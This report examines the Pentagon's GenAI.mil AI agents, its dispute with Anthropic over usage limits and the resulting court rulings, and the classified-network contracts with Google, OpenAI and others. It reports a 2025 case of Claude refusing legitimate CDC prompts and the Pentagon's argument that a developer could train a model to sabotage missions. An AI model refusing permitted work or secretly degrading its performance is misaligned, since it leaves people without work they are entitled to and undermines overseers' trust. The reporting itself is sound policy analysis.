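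It is unclear what training the Pentagon requires of everyone else. Olness said in August that all users must complete training on rules of behaviour, data security and hallucinations. But *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reports that in December, a year after the platform opened, a Pentagon training board was still working on "very basic" AI requirements for personnel. Olness may have been describing a condition for using GenAI.mil, while the board was writing a broader standard. But if there was such a condition, either the training figures left out most of the people who had met it or the Pentagon wasn't enforcing it.

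When customers can't switch off an unauthorised feature, Google Cloud advises them to train their personnel not to use it. An employee who has never had the training therefore leaves a gap in the security controls and may also produce bad drafts.

### Testing and authorisation

Robert Malpass, CDAO's deputy for intelligence, said a test and evaluation team was "working tirelessly" on how to judge the safety and reliability of work that uses AI. The team could greatly improve the eight ready-made agents, since each repair helps every user. But it couldn't test every custom agent, because at an hour each, half a million agents would take about 240 people a full year. The Pentagon hasn't published the team's methods or results. In February, DefenseScoop described the department as "broadly unforthcoming" about how it was resolving concerns over the platform.

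Most of the testing therefore falls to the builders, and one successful trial is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. The same agent can give different answers to the same request, as the Marine Corps warned its users. If an agent fails one time in ten, the captain's single trial on last year's exercise has a 90% chance of succeeding. She would need 29 successful trials in a row to be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 10% of the time. Few people will run that many trials for an after-action report, but it would be a reasonable requirement for an agent that thousands of people use.

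Officials also point to the agents' authorisation to operate at IL5. The unnamed official told Breaking Defense that it showed the agents met "rigorous security controls" for handling the department's information. These controls help keep outsiders away from the data, and a boundary that excludes live connections would prevent an outage like Amazon's. But none of the controls checks whether a report is true. The authorising official can't know that the captain's convoy was waiting at a locked gate, or that somebody will later upload an outdated fitness standard.

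The data that agents read can also be wrong. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found CDAO had failed to implement several required interface controls for Advana, now the War Data Platform. These controls check data as it passes between systems. If records were lost in transfer, an agent could read the platform correctly and still give the wrong answer. A user who followed Olness's advice and checked a dashboard on the same platform might see the same wrong number, and would have to check the original system to find the error.

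### Audits

No public audit of GenAI.mil or its agents appears to exist. The closest work under way is an evaluation that the DoW Office of Inspector General announced on 29 June 2026 (*Project Announcement*, 2026). It will examine whether the department has acted on open recommendations from earlier reports, including one on how CDAO governs and buys AI. An inspector general's report had also urged CDAO to review existing AI guidance, decide what to keep and approve a policy, according to ExecutiveGov. The evaluation could show whether CDAO has finished its rules, but it isn't designed to measure how often agents make mistakes.

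The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has looked mainly at purchasing. It reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at the Pentagon and three other agencies and recommended that each agency systematically collect the lessons from them. GAO says all four agreed. In a separate study of generative AI at 12 agencies, GAO could review lists of AI uses from only 11, because the Pentagon is exempt from submitting one. Outside researchers studying what the agents do therefore can't start from an official list.

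From October 2025 to February 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general conducted a closer audit of the AI chat tools that the department had given to clinical staff. FedScoop reports that the department lacked proper oversight of the tools, which created risks for patients and limited its ability to monitor errors. According to CDO Magazine, leaders had prioritized wider access and considered some safeguards impractical, and staff sometimes treated the tools like ordinary search engines. The department agreed to improve its monitoring and staff education.

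Much of this resembles the Pentagon's rollout, including Michael's comparison of AI with a web browser. The tasks differ, and a poor meeting summary is less dangerous than a wrong note in a patient's file. But some GenAI.mil agents draft estimates for military operations, and an audit could start with those.

### The argument that delay is also dangerous

Pentagon officials accept that moving fast on AI is risky but argue that moving slowly is worse. The January AI strategy held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in CNAS, 2026). Alignment here means that an AI system pursues the goals its users intend. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.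 At a conference in the spring, Malpass said he was on "team 'Go Fast'". Speaking alongside him, Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting second-in-command, said the military couldn't keep taking five to ten years to adopt new technology.

Supporters of the tools on GenAI.mil have a good case. Staff who lack an approved tool may paste sensitive text into a public one, as the Air Force feared before it released NIPRGPT. Staff also learn what agents are good for by using them, and drafting on an unclassified network is a relatively safe way to learn. Human clerks make mistakes too, and the Pentagon would have waited indefinitely if it had held back the tools until it could guarantee that every draft was correct.

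The argument is weaker for agents that can change records or send messages, because a person may not be able to correct an error before it takes effect. CNAS called the Pentagon's urgency appropriate but expected alignment to become more important. The race with China can't justify the same haste for every task, because an enemy gains little if the Pentagon takes another month to automate award nominations.

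The Pentagon could have added most of the missing safeguards without delaying the launch. It could have opened Agent Designer on the same day in March and then checked a few hundred drafts a week against their sources. According to the Department of War, the January strategy already requires its main AI projects, including GenAI.mil, to demonstrate progress to the deputy secretary every month. The Pentagon could include the error rate from the weekly checks in that review.

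## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Until early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of the Pentagon's most important AI suppliers. The Pentagon had vetted it for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and in July 2025 CDAO awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude was reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most advanced available) on the Pentagon's classified systems, where it ran inside other contractors' products, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

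The dispute grew out of talks in the autumn of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy, the list of things customers agree not to do with its models. Anthropic gave up most of the list but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without human oversight. Later that year the Pentagon extended its demand to every use of Claude, including the systems where it was already running under both limits.

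### The January memorandums and lawful-use terms

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three coordinated memorandums on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The one that affected Anthropic was Hegseth's AI strategy, in which the Pentagon called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract.

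An intelligence office might buy a commercial database of phone locations covering millions of Americans, and its lawyers might conclude that this is legal. Lawful-use terms would then let analysts use a model to reconstruct each person's daily movements, but Anthropic's terms would not. The choice of terms therefore matters only when a use is legal and the supplier objects to it.

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow the limits in their contract.

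The dispute began before Hegseth's memorandum, since the Pentagon had already demanded lawful-use terms. But the memorandum probably made a compromise harder, because any deal that kept the two limits would now have been an exception to a department-wide rule.

### The failed talks

Emil Michael led the negotiations for the Pentagon. Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, he and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 15 January, Amodei set out his proposed limits in detail. He wrote that he based them on knowledge of how the models fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise.

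Both sides also argued in public, and both complained about it in their emails. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies. In February, an unnamed Pentagon source told reporters that separating from Anthropic would be painful and that the department would make the company "pay a price" for it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they would have the Pentagon treat the same product as both dangerous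 and essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### When the designation happened

News reports give different dates for the designation because the Pentagon announced it before making it formally. The court records give this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posts that he is directing the Pentagon to designate the company |
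| 2 March | Michael completes a four-page memorandum giving the reasons |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the letters, at 8:48 p.m. |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic goes to court in California and Washington |

The formal designation therefore dates from 3 March. Reports that date it to 27 February, such as The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, are describing Hegseth's post. In that post, he also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, "effective immediately". Read literally, that would have barred an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as answering questions about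 its employees' holidays.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so there were two court cases. One law (section 3252) covers sensitive national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in a federal court in California. The other (section 4713) is part of a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. According to Lawfare, a company excluded under that act can take its case to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

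### The case for lawful-use terms

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, rather than a private company, should decide how the military fights. Congress writes the laws, courts interpret them, and an elected president commands the armed forces. Voters can't remove Anthropic's executives. If those executives can forbid something the law allows, they have a power over military operations that nobody gave them. Michael called this "not democratic", and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions.

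There is also a practical argument against the limits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If dozens of small armed boats rushed a warship, and its captain wanted a model to choose targets because her crew couldn't keep up, she would have only seconds to act and no time to call Anthropic. Anthropic may have offered exceptions to make the limits more flexible, but a supplier would still have had to make a decision in the middle of a battle.

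The Pentagon also argued that it has to trust whoever builds its models. Nobody can fully inspect how a model like Claude reaches its answers, so a developer that disapproved of a mission could in theory train the next version to do it badly. Michael argued in his memorandum that the risk had grown during the talks, as Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in the law and became more hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The Pentagon's lawyers mentioned a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

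Those incidents are weak evidence of hostility. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the operation. But the refusals show that a model can fail to do legitimate government work without anyone intending that.

Ending the Pentagon's own purchases of Claude might not have removed it from the department, because contractors also build Claude into products they sell there. A supply-chain designation can cover those products, which makes it a more understandable choice than it first appears. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argued more generally that a company can decline the government's business, but a supplier of critical AI shouldn't keep control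 over lawful military uses.

### The case for the two limits

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. Its objection to autonomous weapons was technical. It had never trained or tested Claude to kill without human oversight, and Claude can invent facts or give different answers to the same question. In the warship example, Claude might mistake a fishing boat for an attacker, and no person would check before the gun fired. Anthropic said Claude couldn't do this work responsibly "at least at present", so its objection might end if the models became reliable enough.

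The objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law, so a better model wouldn't remove it. Congress wrote the rules on surveillance before anyone could analyse so much information so quickly. An agency might legally hold records on millions of people but have enough analysts to study only a few hundred of them. In practice, the lack of analysts protects everyone else. A model could study them all, even if the law hadn't changed. Amodei also warned that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

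Lawful-use terms, which only promise that the law will be obeyed, could not satisfy Anthropic because its concern was that the law allows too much.

Anthropic denied that the limits gave it any control over operations. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Its terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, including some uses it prohibited for ordinary customers.

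The weakness in the surveillance argument is that updating the law is Congress's job, and one company's contract is a poor substitute because the Pentagon can buy a model from a competitor that accepts lawful-use terms. The argument about weapons is stronger, since a developer probably knows things about its model's failures that a customer doesn't. Still, the Pentagon tests models before using them and might reasonably want to decide for itself when one is ready.

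Both sides could have acted on their principles by ending the contract. Anthropic had offered to help with that, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The courts had to decide whether the government could do more than end the contract.

### The California rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She thought the government's measures were meant to punish the company for its views, which the First Amendment's protection of free speech forbids.

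Lin's injunction (2026) restored the legal position that existed before Trump's post, but it didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. The Next Web noted that he also said the ban still stood. He was probably relying on the designation under the 2018 act, which Lin's court had no power to review.

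Lin made her final ruling on 27 August, and decided nearly every claim in Anthropic's favour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that:

- Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252 were retaliation for Anthropic's speech, in breach of the First Amendment.
- The government had breached the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no fair chance to respond before it acted.
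- Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.
- Hegseth had no authority under that law to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.
- The designation was arbitrary, and the Pentagon had skipped steps that the law required.

Much of the ruling was about facts. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. By the end, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and argued only that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

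Lin didn't think officials had really feared sabotage. On the morning of 4 March, two days after completing his memorandum, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He probably would not have done this if he had believed that Anthropic might sabotage American forces.

Anthropic lost one of its main claims, that the government had exceeded the powers Congress had given it. Lin also ruled for some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but found that it had given her almost nothing to defer to.

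### The Washington rulings

The government did better in the D.C. Circuit, which considered only the designation under the 2018 act. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during the war with Iran. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

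On 25 September the same judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he hadn't exceeded his powers under the act or the Constitution. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

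As a result, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Washington ruling didn't revive the wider measures that Lin had found unlawful. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore use Claude for its own office work, but not in a product for the Pentagon.

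The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but the judges clearly disagreed about the danger. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing security work. Lin found that Anthropic can't reach an installed model, but the company could in theory make the change in a later version before delivering it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model first, and that the government had never explained why this wouldn't be enough. Tests might miss a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions, so Katsas's fear isn't absurd. But any AI company could hide such a flaw, and the case against Anthropic in particular depends on how one interprets its behaviour in the talks.

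On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

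Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the September ruling may not be the last. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and neither the court nor the parties seem to have announced a decision or settlement since.

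### Renewed dealings with the government

Anthropic and the government kept working together in other areas while they fought in court. On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced a project to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. Anthropic called the talks productive.

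Around the same time, news reports cited in Lin's August ruling said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. If the reports were right, the NSA was starting to use an Anthropic model about six weeks after Hegseth designated the company, while other parts of the department were under orders to remove its products.

The NSA may have had an exemption, or it may have thought the cybersecurity benefits were worth the risk. Either would suggest the Pentagon considered the risk manageable in at least some settings. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it wanted to work with a company it called an intolerable danger.

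### Whether the dispute led to Google's rollout

Google's agents reached GenAI.mil on 10 March, 11 days after Hegseth's post and one day after Anthropic sued. Despite the timing, the dispute with Anthropic was probably not why the Pentagon turned to Google for the unclassified agents.

Gemini had been on the platform since 9 December, and DefenseScoop's report on that launch already mentioned "emerging agentic tools". In its January strategy, the Department of War asked for a first demonstration of its Enterprise Agents project within six months. An agent launch in March fits that schedule, and the Pentagon would have had reason to go ahead with one even if Anthropic had accepted every term.

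The agents also did not replace anything. Anthropic's models had been expected on GenAI.mil but never reached it, so its users lost no tools when Hegseth designated the company.

The 11 days prove little about whether the dispute affected the launch. Agent Designer was an existing commercial product, so the Pentagon could perhaps have switched it on for three million people within days. Officials also had much longer than 11 days to prepare for a break with Anthropic, because they had known about the disagreement since the autumn and were threatening the company by mid-February. The dispute could therefore have brought the launch forward by some weeks, or influenced the choice of date, even if the project was already under way.

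The Pentagon could largely settle this by publishing the date it scheduled the launch or authorised the agents to operate. A date in January would rule out the designation as the reason, but one in early March would leave the question open, because officials often finish paperwork just before a launch.

The dispute may have helped Google even if it didn't cause the rollout. With Claude absent, staff who built agents on GenAI.mil in the spring could use only Gemini. But ChatGPT and Grok didn't arrive until the end of August, although neither OpenAI nor xAI was in a comparable fight with the Pentagon. Claude might have taken just as long without the dispute, so Google might have had the platform to itself for most of that time anyway.

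The dispute probably mattered much more on classified networks. If Claude really was the only frontier model there, the order to remove it within 180 days left the Pentagon needing a replacement by early September. Google might have been added to those networks anyway, given the Pentagon's earlier plans for them. But the Pentagon now had a deadline and had just banned its established supplier, which must have strengthened Google's negotiating position.

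## Google's agreement for classified networks

Google agreed on 27 April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work, seven weeks after Michael said he was discussing it with the company. Neither side has published the agreement, and most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from unnamed sources cited by the news outlet The Information.

### How the talks ended

During the negotiations, The Information reported that, according to one source, the two sides were discussing all lawful uses, as Hegseth's January memorandum required. Google had also proposed wording to prevent the use of its AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight. The contract reportedly includes similar wording, in a weak form.

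Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg Law's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Hundreds of Google employees had urged the company that day to refuse classified military work. After The Information reported the deal on Tuesday, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its existing contract and would provide API access.

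An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to a model directly. A programmer could use one to build Gemini into an intelligence database, so that analysts could use the model without opening a chatbot. In September an official complained that GenAI.mil offered no API access (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So the April agreement does more than extend GenAI.mil to secret networks.

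Google amended a July 2025 contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, covering this contract and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google also agreed to advise CDAO on AI strategy, brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, and lead seminars on responsible AI.

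The companies were also supposed to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She has a point, but a model's developer usually knows most about how it fails, so the Pentagon would do better to add an independent assessment than to drop the developer's.

The documents include OpenAI's amendment for classified networks but not Google's, which the government had not released as of September. The Intercept found a fully redacted section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's papers but no such section in Google's. Google's agreement may still contain one, because it would probably be in the unreleased amendment.

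### The reported terms

| Term | Source | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Google amended an existing contract and provides API access | Google | Google |
| The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose" | The Information | A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" wording |
| The models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight | Contract wording quoted by The Information | Google has stated a similar position, but not that it is in the contract |
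| Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions | Contract wording quoted by The Information | None from Google |
| Google must help adjust safety settings when the government asks | The Information's description | None from Google |

The permission for lawful use is the best supported of the disputed terms. An official in Michael's office confirmed it to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026), and an unnamed source confirmed it to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

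The wording on surveillance and weapons is harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, an early report, described a deal without restrictions on either. But *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, repeats contract language from The Information that does contain some. The parties agree that the system is not intended for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets. The contract sentence ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control".

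That last phrase might apply only to weapons, or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could use Gemini for mass surveillance of Americans without going against the sentence, as long as someone supervised it appropriately. The quoted passage doesn't define "appropriate", though the rest of the contract might.

The agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", according to The Jerusalem Post. This would prevent a commander from having to call a supplier during a battle, a situation Michael had objected to in the talks with Anthropic. Google may still be able to end the contract or decline to build something new, since neither would control a particular operation. The clause leaves open who decides whether an operation is lawful. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide, because a secret use of AI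 is unlikely to come before a court.

Safety settings and filters determine which requests a model answers and which it blocks. There are good reasons to change them for military work. For example, a filter meant for the public might stop an analyst from translating a captured bomb-making manual. But loosening that filter could also let other users get help with requests that Google had good reason to block. The Next Web reported that the government has the right to ask for changes, whereas Reuters reported that Google must help make them, in which case Google couldn't simply refuse.

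In a more general statement, Google told the Washington Examiner that providing API access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", with standard industry terms was a responsible approach. It also said it remained committed to a "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight, though that commitment doesn't show that its contract enforces those limits.

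### Statements of intent and enforceable limits

Suppose an intelligence office has bought location records for 30 million American phones. An analyst asks Gemini to find every phone that was at any of 12 political protests last year and to list where each owner lives and works. The office's lawyers conclude that this is legal because the records were for sale.

Under lawful-use terms alone, the request goes ahead.

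Under the reported Google wording, the request would probably still go ahead. The office might recognise it as mass surveillance, which the parties agreed the system "should not" do, but lawyers usually read "should not" as a recommendation and "shall not" as an obligation. The office could also argue that the analyst provides the human oversight, and that Google has no veto over a lawful operational decision. Google could cite the sentence in a later dispute as evidence of what both sides intended, but the analyst would already have her list.

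Suppose the contract said, "The Pentagon shall not use Gemini to track Americans who are not under individual investigation, and Google may suspend the service if it does." Even if the request was legal, it would breach the contract. The lawyers would have to tell the analyst to stop, and Google could suspend the service if she carried on.

However, Google would first have to find out, and The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* pointed out that the company can't see requests or answers on a classified network cut off from the internet. An effective limit therefore also needs either a filter that blocks the request or a record that someone outside the office checks. A filter would be weak protection under the reported terms, since the Pentagon could ask Google to adjust it.

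Keeping records is more promising. *Drawing the Line*, a 2026 analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed that the military consider logging high-risk uses, registering changes to safety settings, and having independent auditors examine how it uses AI on classified networks. The Pentagon's inspector general could do the audits, since its staff can hold the necessary clearances. That would also address Michael's complaint about unelected executives, because a public official would enforce the limit and Google would have no say in operations.

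The statement of intent still has some value. Pentagon officials say they don't want to use AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and a cautious lawyer could cite it when advising against a doubtful request. But it is less useful when Google and the Pentagon disagree, which is when a contractual limit matters most.

### How OpenAI's terms compare

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks two months before Google and published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). On 2 March, OpenAI added stricter language on surveillance.

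| Subject | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes, consistent with safety and oversight protocols |
| Domestic surveillance | "Should not" | "Shall not be intentionally used", including with commercially acquired personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" without appropriate human oversight | "Will not" independently direct them where law or policy requires human control |
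| Safety controls | Google helps change them on request | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
| Company staff | None reported | Cleared engineers help the government, with safety researchers involved |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion reported | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |

The request about protesters would probably breach OpenAI's contract. The contract's surveillance ban is worded as mandatory and covers bought data, and OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation. But the ban covers only deliberate surveillance. If the analyst searched for one foreign agent's contacts and the results included 5,000 Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it hadn't deliberately surveilled any of them.

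The comparison is less favourable to OpenAI on weapons. Its limit applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so the limit could shrink if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, and the published passage gives January 2023 as the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But the sentence containing the limit has no date. Google's wording isn't tied to existing rules and explicitly includes target selection, so it is broader than OpenAI's but probably harder to enforce.

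OpenAI relies more on technical protection. It runs the models in the cloud and doesn't install them on devices in the field, where they could guide a weapon without a connection. This makes it harder to put ChatGPT inside a drone, but it does much less to stop someone at a headquarters from using it to draw up a list of targets, because that can be done over a network.

OpenAI hasn't published the whole contract, so outsiders can't check whether other clauses weaken these protections, as The Intercept noted in March. The freedom-of-information lawsuit later produced a contract document that described "OpenAI Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer told the outlet this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI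 said the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. The Pentagon said no active contract with OpenAI contained it.

Even if OpenAI refused, the draft is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. It also makes the reported clause on Google's safety settings more believable, because both would help the Pentagon get a model that turns down fewer requests.

Axios described Google's contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, which seems accurate on surveillance and safety controls. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. It isn't public whether the Pentagon offered those terms to Google.

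### Seven companies or eight

On Friday 1 May, four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements to put companies' AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. It initially named seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) listed those seven at 13:32 GMT. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later.

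Articles from that morning therefore list seven companies, including the Reuters report in Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. Later articles list eight, as does the current version of the War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* excludes Google from the count in its headline because Google's deal was already in the news. That omission also suggests that Google's place on the list reflects the April amendment and not another contract. Some reports name xAI where others name SpaceX, because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

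The eight companies offer different products and services, not eight competing chatbots. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are large cloud providers that can host other companies' models, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released a model when Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth about the agreements in July.

The Pentagon said that a range of suppliers would prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one company. Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The best model changes every few months, and a department tied to one supplier can't easily switch.

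Having several suppliers also weakens each company's influence over how the Pentagon uses its model, as the Fudan analysis observed. If Google objected to the request about protesters, the office could send it to a model whose supplier did not. Even an enforceable limit in Google's contract would restrict only Google's model. A rule that protected people whichever model was used would have to come from Congress or the Pentagon.

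### Senator Warren's letter and other action in Congress

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July about the agreements. Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful information about safeguards. She also objected that its announcement cited only usage figures as evidence of success, including "hundreds of thousands" of agents on GenAI.mil. That figure was doubtful, since an official had counted 103,000 about two weeks before the announcement.

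Her letter contained ten numbered questions, four of them with several parts, and asked for answers by 20 July. They covered:

- the full contracts with all eight companies, any differences between them, and whether the Pentagon had offered others terms that it refused Anthropic
- how it chose the companies, Reflection in particular, and whether talks with any others had failed or were planned
- the safeguards on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance
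- whether it uses AI to select targets or to analyse bulk data about Americans, and how it checks targeting information
- how it chooses a model for a task and compares the accuracy of different models

The request for the contracts is the most useful because an answer would settle much of the uncertainty about Google's terms. Secrecy is a weak reason to refuse it. A contract can set limits on what the Pentagon may do without revealing any operation, and OpenAI has already published its wording on these subjects.

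It is unclear whether Hegseth replied, but Google's terms were still not public seven weeks after the deadline, when The Intercept was waiting for the classified amendment. Warren had made a similar request in March and said in July that the Pentagon had provided no details beyond the permission for lawful use. The defense secretary doesn't have to answer a letter from one senator, but a committee can issue a subpoena or write a reporting requirement into law.

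Warren also pointed out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Pentagon's own directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May that policy on these weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to the Fudan analysis. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said policy lagged behind the technology. An update could tighten or loosen the rules, and could change what the companies' contracts allow in practice.

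When Google signed, Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. Advocates hoped to add some to the annual defense policy bill, which committees in both chambers were due to consider over the summer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, wanted more openness about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" that would give a person at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision.

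According to the Fudan analysis, Cameron Stanley said that strikes in the war with Iran using Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, covered 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 targets a day, so applying such a rule to each one would have added less than half an hour a day and hardly slowed the campaign. The rule might stop someone from approving a strike by reflex, but five seconds isn't long enough to find out whether a building is a school.

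### What actually runs on classified networks

In the May announcement, the Pentagon described only plans: the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products.

In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had finished moving months earlier. He said Maven's users had liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and had found Grok much faster than either.

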